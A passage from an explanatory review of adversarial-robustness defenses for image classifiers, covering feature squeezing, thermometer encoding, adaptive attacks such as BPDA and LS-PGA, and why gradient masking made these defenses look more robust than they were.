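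Xu and colleagues attributed the lower success rates to the different network and the stricter threshold. If the network gives the wrong class a probability of at least p for the image and for every squeezed copy, the score cannot exceed 2(1 − p). A p of about 85% therefore guarantees a score below the old threshold of 0.3076, but guaranteeing a score below the new threshold requires a p of 99.86%.

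Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount. The successful examples had average L∞ distances of 0.79 to 0.89, nearly enough to turn a black pixel white, and some were hard to recognize. When they clipped every change to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rates fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for both targeted ones.

This is a weak test, because the attack didn't account for the limit when computing its changes. It minimized L2 distance, which allows large changes to a few pixels, and clipping then removed most of those changes. A fair test would have used an attack that applies the limit at every step, such as PGD, which can compensate by changing other pixels.

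Even so, the result may be close to the truth for MNIST, where a limit of 0.3 lets the attacker flip only the grey pixels along the edges of the digit, so the rounded copy stays almost the same. That reasoning doesn't apply to colour images, because the CIFAR-10 detector rounds to 5 bits, and a change of 8/255 then moves nearly every pixel to another level. The detector's threshold is 1.1402. By the same arithmetic, an adversarial example passes if the wrong class keeps a probability of at least 43% in every copy. Xu and colleagues did not run the attack on colour images, because they had no version of the non-local means filter that worked with the attack software.

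### Random cutoffs

Xu and colleagues then suggested making the squeezers unpredictable. They drew the cutoff for rounding MNIST pixels from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. With no limit on the size of the changes, the attack's success rates fell to about 17%, 16% and 8%.

An attacker can prepare for a randomly chosen cutoff by making an example that works at several cutoffs. Xu and colleagues tested an attack that optimized against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once, a range that covers about 89% of the random draws.

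| Detector | Attack | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | Original | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random cutoff | Original | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff | Three cutoffs at once | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

The new attack regained more than half of the success lost to randomness, and for the least likely class it did slightly better than the original attack had done against the fixed cutoff. But it had to distort the images more to counter the randomness. The average L2 distance rose from 2.80 to 3.63 for untargeted examples and from 4.67 to 5.76 for those aimed at the least likely class, and many of the images became unrecognizable. Because the attack used only three cutoffs, this experiment can't show how far a more thorough attacker would get.

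### Raising the confidence

A simpler attack needs no information about the squeezers. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, used the same networks, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, but changed one setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack, κ. This is the margin by which the raw score of the wrong class must exceed that of every other class. Xu and colleagues had set it to 10.

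A margin of 10 already makes the wrong class about 22,000 times as probable as any other, so raising it hardly changes the output for the unsqueezed image, but it does affect the squeezed copies. If squeezing shifts the raw scores by 15 points toward the correct class, an example with a margin of 10 reverts to the correct label. With a margin of 40, the example stays wrong by 25 points, and the outputs for the squeezed and unsqueezed images agree almost perfectly.

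The table shows how often the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack both fooled the network and evaded the joint detector, on 100 images from each dataset. The distances are averages for the three goals, from lowest to highest.

| Dataset | Margin κ | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0–3.2 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 67% | 91% | 3.0–4.8 |
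| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 97% | 100% | 3.6–5.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.3–0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 51% | 6% | 0.7–1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 1.4–2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8–5.0 |

On MNIST, another attack, EAD, evaded the detector more often than Carlini–Wagner at lower margins. EAD also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates them in fewer pixels. With a margin of 20, it evaded the detector on 80% of untargeted attempts, compared with 15% for Carlini–Wagner.

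These results show that the 68%, 44% and 24% in the reply came from a weak attack, since high-confidence examples nearly always passed the same detector. They don't show whether an attacker can evade the detector on MNIST within an L∞ limit of 0.3, because all the MNIST examples had average L∞ distances above 0.56. BIM does enforce a limit, but it reached its highest success rate on MNIST only at 0.9, where the digits were visibly damaged.

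On CIFAR-10, untargeted BIM succeeded on every image with an L∞ distance of 0.07, or about 18/255. This is roughly twice the usual budget, but Sharma and Chen judged the visual distortion minimal. Aldahdooh and colleagues later explained the detector's misses in their own tests in a similar way, saying that its squeezers suit only small distortions.

### Adaptive attacks on colour images

Two studies from 2019 ran the tests that were missing from the reply. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) attacked the joint squeezers that Xu and colleagues recommended for each dataset, including non-local means. To compute gradients, it treated the steps without useful gradients as if they left the image unchanged, a trick called the straight-through estimator. The attack aimed for a randomly chosen class and succeeded on 98.1% of MNIST images, 100% of CIFAR-10 images and 85.1% of ImageNet images. The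 average L2 distance from the original image was 5.67 on MNIST and 1.24 on CIFAR-10. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a larger distance, 1.74.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tested an attack that enforced an L∞ limit at every step. If h(x′) is the network's output for the altered image, t the attacker's target class and F₁, F₂ and F₃ the three squeezers, the attack minimizes

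cross-entropy(h(x′), t) + Σᵢ ‖h(x′) − h(Fᵢ(x′))‖₁.

The first term pushes the image towards the target class. The sum contains the L1 distances that the detector measures, so the attacker reduces the detection score directly. For the gradients of rounding and non-local means, the attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which generalizes the straight-through trick.

They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 20% of clean images, instead of the original 5%. On ImageNet it then caught 0.3% of the adversarial examples from a PGD-style attack and none from a Carlini–Wagner-style attack. On CIFAR-10 it caught 7.4% and 9.6%, respectively. All four rates are below the 20% that would be caught by flagging one image in five at random.

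On ImageNet, with a 10% false alarm rate, the detector caught 67.2% of PGD examples from an attacker who knew only the network, but 0.2% from one who also knew about the detector. It caught just 2.0% of Carlini–Wagner examples even when the attacker knew only the network.

The perturbation limit in these tests was 0.1, or about 26/255, which is more than three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and often leaves visible traces. But it is only a third of the 0.3 at which Xu and colleagues reported almost no successful attacks on MNIST, so their result for clipped perturbations doesn't carry over to colour images.

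### Is detection easier than classification?

Feature squeezing, like other detectors, relies on adversarial examples being easier to detect than to classify correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that this advantage is limited, because a detector that is robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust to changes of size ε/2, if computing time doesn't matter.

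Here a detector is robust on an image if it gives the correct label for the clean image and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. The classifier receives an image that an attacker may have altered by up to ε/2, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

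The search always finds an image, because the clean image is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one, and the detector rejects every misclassified image within that distance, so the classifier's answer is correct. In the theory of error-correcting codes, the same argument shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

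Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For feature squeezing on ImageNet, the original results imply a robust accuracy of at least 67% at an L2 distance of 1.0, after subtracting false alarms, missed attacks and ordinary errors. The theorem would then guarantee a classifier with at least 67% robust accuracy at a distance of 0.5, but the best classifier Tramèr used for comparison had 54%. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the state of the art, although none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough.

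This doesn't prove the results wrong, because the implied classifier is far too slow to build. For an ImageNet photograph, its second step searches a space with more than 150,000 dimensions. Tramèr answers that nobody knows how to gain robustness by using more computing time on each image, and that the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of training data. The comparison is also a little unfair to Xu and colleagues, because it treats their detection rates as estimates for the worst possible attack. They had measured only static attacks and warned that adaptive ones might succeed.

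Defenses with mathematical guarantees can be compared more reliably, because no stronger attack can lower their guaranteed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255. A certified detector had a similar guaranteed accuracy, 37%, for changes twice as large (up to 8/255), which closely matches the factor of two that the theorem predicts.

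## How does thermometer encoding work, and what did it report?

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that different brightness levels use different weights in the network's first layer. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, combined it with adversarial training and reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest white-box attack, compared with 50% for the best earlier defense. The reported accuracy would still rank first on Bunzel's 2026 list. However, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced the defense's accuracy to 30%, and to 0% for a network without adversarial training.

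### Why change only the input?

Buckman and colleagues started from the linear explanation of adversarial examples and reasoned that a strongly nonlinear step would stop small input changes from adding up. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that networks built from very nonlinear units resisted adversarial examples better, but these networks were hard to train and did worse on clean images.

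In the workshop slides *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow (2017) explained that training a network requires changes to the weights to have large, predictable effects on the output, while defending it requires changes to the input to have small or unpredictable effects. Goodfellow resolved this conflict by altering only the input layer and training the rest as usual. No trainable weights come before that layer, so training never needs a gradient to pass back through it.

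Earlier work also suggested that networks can learn from coded pixels. PixelRNN, a model that generates images one pixel at a time, had worked well with a separate code for each of the 256 possible values of a colour channel.

### From a pixel value to a row of bits

The encoder first divides the range from 0 to 1 into k equal buckets with upper boundaries 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. A value x belongs to the bucket with the smallest boundary at or above it:

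b(x) = the smallest i for which x ≤ i/k.

The definition in *Thermometer Encoding* has "largest" instead of "smallest". This must be a slip, because every value is at most 1, so "largest" would put them all in bucket k. The paper's examples follow the rule above, as does one from Wiyatno and colleagues, in which 0.72 falls in bucket 8 of 10.

A one-hot code has k bits, all zero except the one at position b(x). A thermometer code has ones at position b(x) and everywhere after it. It is the running sum of the one-hot code: reading from the left, the sum stays at 0 until it meets the single one, and then stays at 1. With ten levels, three pixel values look like this:

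| Pixel value | Rounded to the middle of its bucket | Bucket | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.15 | 2 | 0100000000 | 0111111111 |
| 0.66 | 0.65 | 7 | 0000001000 | 0000001111 |
| 0.92 | 0.95 | 10 | 0000000001 | 0000000001 |

In this order a dark pixel has many ones and a bright pixel has few. Athalye and colleagues flip every bit, writing 0.66 as 1111110000. The choice doesn't affect what a network can compute, because reversing the sign of each first-layer weight and adjusting the biases compensates for it. The codes below follow the table.

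Thermometer encoding with k levels turns each colour channel into k channels. Google's patent on the method, *Increasing security of neural networks by discretizing neural network inputs* (Roy, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of three buckets, which turn the three channels of a colour image into nine. With the 16 levels that Buckman and colleagues normally used, a CIFAR-10 image grows from 3,072 numbers to 49,152 bits. Only the first layer of the network has to grow to take the larger input. The extra weights were 0.08% of the total for CIFAR-10, so Buckman and colleagues thought it unlikely that the larger network explained their results.

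### Different values, different weights

Buckman and colleagues drew a sharp line between rounding, which they called quantization, and their vector codes, for which they reserved the word "discretization".

Take one pixel and one unit in the first layer. If the network receives the pixel as a number, the pixel contributes w·x to the unit, and a change of a given size has the same effect at any brightness. Rounding turns this straight line into a staircase with equal steps. With a one-hot code, the contribution is the single weight at position b(x), so the network looks up a separate weight for each bucket, much as a language model looks up a vector for each word. With a thermometer code, the contribution is the sum

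w_b(x) + … + w_k.

Brightening a pixel from bucket 7 to bucket 8 turns off bit 7 and removes w₇ from this sum. Each boundary has its own weight, so the sum can rise or fall by a different amount at each one. A network can therefore learn to react strongly at one brightness and not at all at another. If it learns the same weight for every bit, the result is equivalent to ordinary rounding. The encoding allows a nonlinear response but doesn't guarantee one, so any gain has to come from training.

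The gain also can't depend on discarding information. With 256 levels, the code preserves every pixel value in an 8-bit image, and the network still has a separate weight for each value.

Buckman and colleagues plotted how a network responded to a pixel's value after adversarial training on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. Changing a black or white pixel by up to 0.3 barely affected its contribution if it was thermometer-encoded. If the pixel was rounded instead, its contribution still changed roughly in proportion to the change in value.

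### Why the order of the buckets matters

One-hot codes lose the information that bucket 7 is closer to bucket 8 than to bucket 2, because any two different codes differ in two bits and are √2 apart. Thermometer codes keep this information because they differ in one bit for each bucket boundary between two values. The codes for 0.66 and 0.92 differ in three bits and are √3 apart, while those for 0.13 and 0.66 differ in five bits and are √5 apart.

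With either a thermometer or a one-hot code, a single first-layer unit can represent exactly the same step functions of pixel brightness, but the network learns them differently. Adjusting one thermometer weight shifts the contribution of every bucket up to that weight's boundary, so neighbouring buckets share most of what the network learns. With a one-hot code, the network has to learn each bucket separately, including those for brightness levels that seldom occur in the training images.

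Because of this property, thermometer codes are still used outside defense, especially in networks made of logic operations, which need binary inputs. *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026) uses a thermometer code to turn 95 measurements of brain activity into 1,425 bits while preserving their order. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) estimates gradients by flipping one bit at a time, which works only if each flip represents a small change in the original value.

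### What a budget of 0.031 can reach

With 16 levels, each bucket is 1/16 = 0.0625 wide. Buckman and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10, so the attacker can move a value anywhere within a window 0.062 wide. That is slightly narrower than a bucket, so the window never contains more than one boundary. The chance that it contains one is

0.062 / 0.0625 = 99.2%.

About 99% of positions in an interior bucket can therefore reach exactly one neighbouring bucket, and the rest can reach none. The darkest and brightest buckets have only one neighbour, so about half of their positions cannot reach another bucket.

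*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this count. Adding up the number of boundaries within ε of each input value gives the largest number of thermometer bits that any change within the budget can flip. For a CIFAR-10 image at 16 levels, at most one bit per value can flip, or 3,072 of the 49,152 bits.

This restriction leaves the attacker with about as much choice as rounding to 16 levels does. For nearly every value, the attacker can still choose between keeping it in its bucket and moving it to the next one. The difficulty is finding the right combination of some 3,000 such choices without a useful gradient from the encoder to guide the search.

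### Discrete gradient ascent

The gradient can't pass through the encoder to the pixels, but an attacker can still compute how the loss changes with each bit of the code. Buckman and colleagues built two attacks on this gradient. Discrete gradient ascent, the simpler one, keeps every pixel in a valid code at every step:

1. Shift each pixel by a random amount within the budget and encode the result.
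2. For each pixel, list the buckets within ε of its original value.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current code z.
4. Estimate the harm of moving the pixel to each bucket l on the list, which is (τ(l) − z)·∇L, where τ(l) is the thermometer code for bucket l.
5. Move every pixel to its most harmful bucket, then repeat from step 3.

The printed formula subtracts the codes in the opposite order, which would choose the bucket that lowers the loss most, but the text makes clear that the aim is to raise the loss.

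With a budget of 0.05, the pixel with value 0.66 from the table can stay in bucket 7, with code 0000001111, or move to bucket 8, with code 0000000111. The two codes differ only in bit 7. If the gradient for that bit is −0.3, turning it off should raise the loss by about 0.3, so the attack moves the pixel to bucket 8. If the gradient is +0.3, it leaves the pixel in bucket 7.

The attack's weakness is that its predictions are approximate. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a bit, but the attack uses it to predict the effect of fully flipping thousands of bits at once. The attack can't test changes smaller than a full flip.

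### LS-PGA

Logit-space projected gradient ascent, LS-PGA for short, lets a pixel sit partly in one bucket and partly in another while the search is running. It resembles the Gumbel-softmax attack by He and colleagues, but it doesn't draw a random level at every step. It works as follows:

1. Give each pixel a number, called a logit, for every bucket. For buckets within ε of the original value, draw it from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For all others, set it to −∞, so that they never receive any probability.
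2. Divide the logits by a temperature T and apply a softmax to get probabilities over the reachable buckets.
3. Take the running sum of the probabilities. The result is a soft thermometer code, whose entries can lie between 0 and 1.
4. Compute the loss on the soft code and its gradient with respect to the logits.
5. Move each logit by a fixed step ξ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
6. Adjust the temperature and repeat from step 2.
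7. At the end, put each pixel in the bucket with the largest logit and use the ordinary thermometer code for that bucket.

In the 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding*, step 5 adds the gradient itself, multiplied by ξ, instead of its sign.

Suppose the pixel with value 0.66 starts with logits of 0.4 for bucket 7 and 0.1 for bucket 8. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43, and the running sum is

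(0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.57, 1, 1, 1).

If lowering the seventh entry raises the loss, the attack lowers the logit for bucket 7 and raises the one for bucket 8. Once bucket 8 has the larger logit, the pixel moves to that bucket.

Lowering the temperature brings the soft code closer to a real thermometer code, while raising it spreads the probability and lets more of the gradient through. Buckman and colleagues say the temperature decays during the attack, but their formula multiplies it by 1.2 at each step, which would raise it, so they probably meant to divide by 1.2. On MNIST, keeping the temperature constant gave only slightly worse results.

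They found LS-PGA stronger than discrete gradient ascent in every case, and used it for all their main tests.

The step size is harder to understand. Buckman and colleagues give it as 0.01, with seven steps on CIFAR-10 and one random start. A CIFAR-10 value normally has two reachable buckets, and the gap between their starting logits has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Each step can close the gap by at most 0.02, so seven steps can close at most 0.14. By this arithmetic, the gradient changes the final bucket of only about 4% of values and the random start decides the rest, which makes the attack little better than random noise.

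Buckman and colleagues may have run a stronger attack than they described. Training on near-random noise usually gives very little robustness, yet their adversarially trained model kept some accuracy even against the later attack by Athalye and colleagues. On MNIST, they tried step sizes of 1 and 0.001, and the thermometer model's accuracy was 93.74% and 93.88%, respectively. They concluded that the choice wasn't critical, but the similar results are odd because the smaller step can barely move the logits in 40 steps.

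### Training on LS-PGA examples

LS-PGA also made adversarial training possible. Following Mądry and colleagues, Buckman and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples, but generated them with LS-PGA instead of PGD. They used the same attack settings for training and testing.

For CIFAR-10 they used a 30-layer wide residual network, a common design for image classification. They trained four versions, which received the pixels as ordinary numbers, numbers rounded to 16 levels, one-hot codes or thermometer codes. They used PGD to attack the versions that take numbers and LS-PGA to attack the versions that take codes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

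| Input | Training | Clean images | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 94.29 | 46.15 | 1.66 |
| Rounded | Clean | 93.49 | 43.89 | 3.57 |
| One-hot | Clean | 93.26 | 52.07 | 53.11 |
| Thermometer | Clean | 94.22 | 48.50 | 50.50 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 87.67 | 59.70 | 41.78 |
| Rounded | Adversarial | 85.75 | 53.53 | 42.09 |
| One-hot | Adversarial | 88.67 | 68.76 | 67.83 |
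| Thermometer | Adversarial | 89.88 | 80.96 | 79.16 |

Without adversarial training, the thermometer network kept 50.50% accuracy under attack, about as much as Mądry and colleagues had achieved using adversarial training. With adversarial training it reached 79.16%, and its accuracy on clean images was also higher than that of the ordinary network trained the same way.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The thermometer network is 29 points ahead of the 50.0% that Mądry and colleagues reported against a seven-step attack (their 46% was for 20 steps), and 37 points ahead of the 41.78% that Buckman and colleagues got in their replication. The replication's narrower network probably explains much of the difference between the two baselines, since Mądry and colleagues had found that larger networks do better in adversarial training.

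The rounded and one-hot networks both divide the range into 16 levels, so they discard the same amount of detail. Yet without adversarial training, the rounded network kept 3.57% accuracy and the one-hot network kept 53.11%. Either the separate weights made the one-hot network far more robust, or LS-PGA is a much weaker attack than PGD. The table doesn't show which is true, but the one-step attack did slightly more damage than the iterative one to both coded networks without adversarial training, which suggests a problem with the iterative attack.

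### Other datasets

Buckman and colleagues repeated the tests on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). Each cell below gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained network, first on clean images and then under the iterative attack. The CIFAR-100 networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

| Dataset | Budget | Attack steps | Ordinary | One-hot | Thermometer |
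|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 98.67 / 93.30 | 98.61 / 94.30 | 99.03 / 94.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 7 | 87.67 / 41.78 | 88.67 / 67.83 | 89.88 / 79.16 |
| SVHN | 0.047 | 10 | 94.79 / 59.63 | 95.12 / 87.34 | 97.74 / 94.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.031 | 7 | 64.46 / 6.02 | 66.54 / 23.35 | 68.44 / 26.85 |

The most striking result was on SVHN, where the thermometer network lost only three percentage points under attack. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by just 0.13 points, compared with 3.11 for the ordinary network. Such a small drop could mean that the defense was excellent or that the training examples were too easy.

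On MNIST the codes hardly helped. The abstract reports an improvement from 93.20% to 94.30%, but the higher figure is for the one-hot network. The thermometer network reached 94.02%, less than the 94.23% for plain rounding, and with 10,000 test images such differences could easily be chance. Without adversarial training, every MNIST network that received codes fell to 0% accuracy under attack. A perturbation budget of 0.3 spans almost five buckets at 16 levels, so an attacker can change each pixel's code far more than on CIFAR-10.

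As is typical, mixing clean images into the training raised the thermometer network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, to 92.32%, and lowered its accuracy under attack, to 65.67%.

Goodfellow's workshop slides were more cautious than the abstract. In them, he called the CIFAR-100 model "still very broken" and noted only a small improvement against adversarial examples transferred from other models.

### How many levels?

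Buckman and colleagues expected fewer levels to lower accuracy on clean images, because the network receives less detail, but to raise robustness, because a given change is less likely to cross a boundary. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. The second column gives the average number of boundaries that a change within the budget of 0.031 can reach from a value in the interior of the range. The other columns give accuracy in percent.

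| Levels | Boundaries within reach | Thermometer, clean | Thermometer, LS-PGA | One-hot, clean | One-hot, LS-PGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 84.47 | 61.88 | 83.67 | 59.59 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 85.17 | 67.23 | 85.62 | 61.98 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 89.88 | 79.16 | 88.54 | 67.83 |
| 32 | 1.98 | 90.30 | 72.91 | 88.56 | 67.82 |
| 64 | 3.97 | 89.95 | 69.37 | 89.63 | 65.63 |

They wrote that the results confirmed both expectations. The clean accuracies mostly fit them, but accuracy under LS-PGA was highest with 16 levels and lowest with 4, where three quarters of interior values can't leave their bucket. On MNIST, accuracy under LS-PGA rose steadily with the number of levels, from 92.62% at 4 to 94.62% at 64. Only their results on transferred examples look more like the pattern they described.

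The expectation is reasonable. Coutinho and colleagues varied only the number of levels in weightless networks, which store binary patterns in lookup tables instead of learning numerical weights. Finer codes made their attacks much more successful, even where clean accuracy hardly changed. The result at 16 levels on CIFAR-10 therefore needs another explanation, and Buckman and colleagues don't offer one. LS-PGA may work poorly at that setting because nearly every value has exactly two options.

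### Did the code break the linearity?

Buckman and colleagues credited the results to a less linear network. They recorded the network's output along a straight line from a clean MNIST image through its adversarial version and beyond. The output for each class followed a few nearly straight pieces in an ordinary network but was jagged and irregular in the thermometer network. Maps of the area around test images showed almost straight boundaries between right and wrong answers for ordinary networks and curved ones for networks that used codes.

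These plots are good evidence that the code made the network less linear. They are weaker evidence that this made it robust, because a jagged loss also hampers any attack that follows gradients. The network may have fewer adversarial examples, or the same number in places that LS-PGA can't find.

Another experiment exposed a weakness that the researchers acknowledged. They trained several MNIST networks with a budget of 0.3 and then attacked them with larger budgets. The networks that used codes held up well to 0.3 but collapsed once the budget exceeded it, while the ordinary network kept some of its robustness. Separate weights for each bucket would explain this. Training with a budget of 0.3 teaches the network to ignore the bucket boundaries that an attacker can reach from a black or white pixel, but it does not limit how much the response can jump at the next boundary.

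## Why did discretized models look robust?

Discretized models looked robust because the attacks in the original tests couldn't handle the discretization and missed adversarial examples that still existed. Xu and colleagues mostly used static attacks, which weren't adapted to the defense. Buckman and colleagues built an attack for the encoded network, LS-PGA, but it was too weak.

### The gradient of a staircase

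A graph of a pixel's rounded value against its original value looks like a staircase. The derivative is zero on each flat step and undefined at each edge, where the value jumps. With 4-bit rounding, the edges on the 0–255 scale are at 8.5, 25.5, 42.5 and so on. Pixels in an ordinary image file have whole-number values, so none of them sits on an edge.

FGSM and PGD get their gradients from the chain rule. If q = Q(x) is the rounded value of a pixel x, then

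dL/dx = (dL/dq)·(dQ/dx) = (dL/dq)·0 = 0.

The loss may depend strongly on the rounded value, but the chain rule multiplies that dependence by rounding's zero derivative, so the gradient is zero. FGSM then adds ε·sign(0) = 0 and returns the original image. PGD stays at its random starting point. An experimenter who overlooks this will measure accuracy on clean or slightly noisy images and report it as robust accuracy. Thermometer encoding has the same problem, because each bit of the code is a step function of the pixel value.

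An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still move most pixel values to a neighbouring level. These moves can change the loss a great deal, but the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to move.

### Failing to find is not the same as not existing

A failed attack shows only that this attack found no adversarial example, not that none exists within the perturbation budget, which is what robustness means. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, point out that a defense can make successful perturbations harder to find without removing them, and that this is hard to distinguish from real robustness.

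Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the model, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

This problem is generally called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues take the term from a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues and apply it to a defense that "does not have useful gradients" for finding adversarial examples. Goodfellow's definition covers gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction.

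Athalye and colleagues introduced the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows necessarily from how a defense is built. They distinguished three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defense contains a non-differentiable step. Rounding and thermometer encoding belong here.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense makes random choices.
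- Exploding or vanishing gradients become uselessly large or small because the defense passes the image through a very long computation.

They examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

A network can also learn to mask its gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites earlier work on adversarial training with one-step attacks. Such training can make the loss so irregular that the linear approximation these attacks depend on no longer works. The paper treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes to measure it directly, much as validation accuracy is used to detect overfitting. This fits the adversarially trained thermometer network, whose robustness was partly real, since it kept some accuracy under the later attack.

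### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. None of them should occur with any model if the attacks work properly.

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and use the black-box attack, so extra knowledge should never hurt.
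- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fail. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the whole image, so every attack should succeed.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. If 100,000 random guesses within the budget include one, a search with a useful gradient should have found one too.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, and a much larger budget should make the attack much more successful.

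They caution that a model could have masked gradients without showing any of these signs. This is more likely if all the attacks in the comparison are weak.

### What the thermometer tables already showed

The results in *Thermometer Encoding* contain the first two signs. Without adversarial training, both coded networks did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 under the one-step attack than under the iterative one, by two percentage points for thermometer codes and one for one-hot codes. The one-point gap could be chance. The extra steps also failed to lower accuracy, which is more revealing because on the ordinary network, going from one step to seven cut accuracy from 46.15% to 1.66%.

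The extra steps also lowered the adversarially trained thermometer network's accuracy by less than 2 points, compared with 18 points for the ordinary network trained in the same way.

A second, clearer sign comes from Buckman and colleagues' tests on adversarial examples made against other networks, using the same budgets. The table compares accuracy, in percent, under the iterative white-box attack with accuracy on examples transferred from an adversarially trained ordinary network. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

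| Dataset | Training | Ordinary, white-box | Ordinary, transferred | Thermometer, white-box | Thermometer, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 1.66 | 45.48 | 50.50 | 57.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 41.78 | 67.0 | 79.16 | 67.96 |
| SVHN | Clean | 6.99 | 42.04 | 56.37 | 41.69 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 59.63 | 46.77 | 94.77 | 48.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 0 | 9.40 | 16.50 | 18.49 |
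| CIFAR-100 | Mixed | 6.02 | 11.77 | 26.85 | 41.97 |

On CIFAR-10, the transferred examples lowered the adversarially trained thermometer network's accuracy to 67.96%, about 11 points below the white-box figure. Athalye and colleagues used this gap to diagnose shattered gradients. On SVHN the gap was 46 points. A white-box attacker can also submit the transferred examples, so the original tables already showed that robust accuracy on SVHN was at most 48.67%, about half the reported 94.77%.

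The SVHN result needs some caution, because the adversarially trained ordinary network was also more accurate under the white-box attack (59.63%) than on transferred examples (46.77%), although it has no encoder to shatter its gradients. Some of the thermometer network's gap between the two attacks may therefore have another cause, such as a white-box attack with too few steps. But that gap is more than three times as large as the ordinary network's, and the thermometer network was only two points more accurate on the transferred examples.

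On CIFAR-10, the sign of masking appears in the thermometer network only after adversarial training. On SVHN, adversarial training widened the gap from 15 points to 46. The encoder blocks gradients with or without adversarial training, so training against LS-PGA may have added further masking. A network can lower its training loss either by classifying adversarial examples correctly or by making its gradients misleading, so that LS-PGA produces examples that are easy to classify.

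CIFAR-100 doesn't show the pattern, since LS-PGA did more damage there than the transferred examples, both with and without adversarial training. This is only weak evidence in the defense's favour, because the transferred examples came from a network that was barely robust, with 6.02% accuracy under attack, and may have been poor. MNIST doesn't show the pattern either. The fifth sign is also absent there, because the coded networks collapsed once the budget exceeded 0.3, so a larger budget clearly helped the attacker.

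Transferred examples also help to explain why 16 levels seemed to work so much better than any other number on CIFAR-10. These are the results for adversarially trained thermometer networks, again as accuracy in percent:

| Levels | LS-PGA | Transferred | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.88 | 72.96 | 61.88 |
| 8 | 67.23 | 71.11 | 67.23 |
| 16 | 79.16 | 67.96 | 67.96 |
| 32 | 72.91 | 59.32 | 59.32 |
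| 64 | 69.37 | 51.82 | 51.82 |

LS-PGA was the stronger attack at 4 and 8 levels but the weaker one from 16 levels upwards. If only the stronger attack counts at each setting, the peak at 16 levels almost disappears. The last column still overstates robustness, because some images that survived one attack will have failed under the other. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it.

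*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) later attacked a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network through substitute models. This attack sometimes got stuck as well, because its loss became constant and its gradient fell to zero. The paper suggests using a higher confidence margin κ in those cases. A zero gradient can therefore come from either the attack or the defense, so a careful experimenter has to check both.

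### Why did plain rounding score so much lower?

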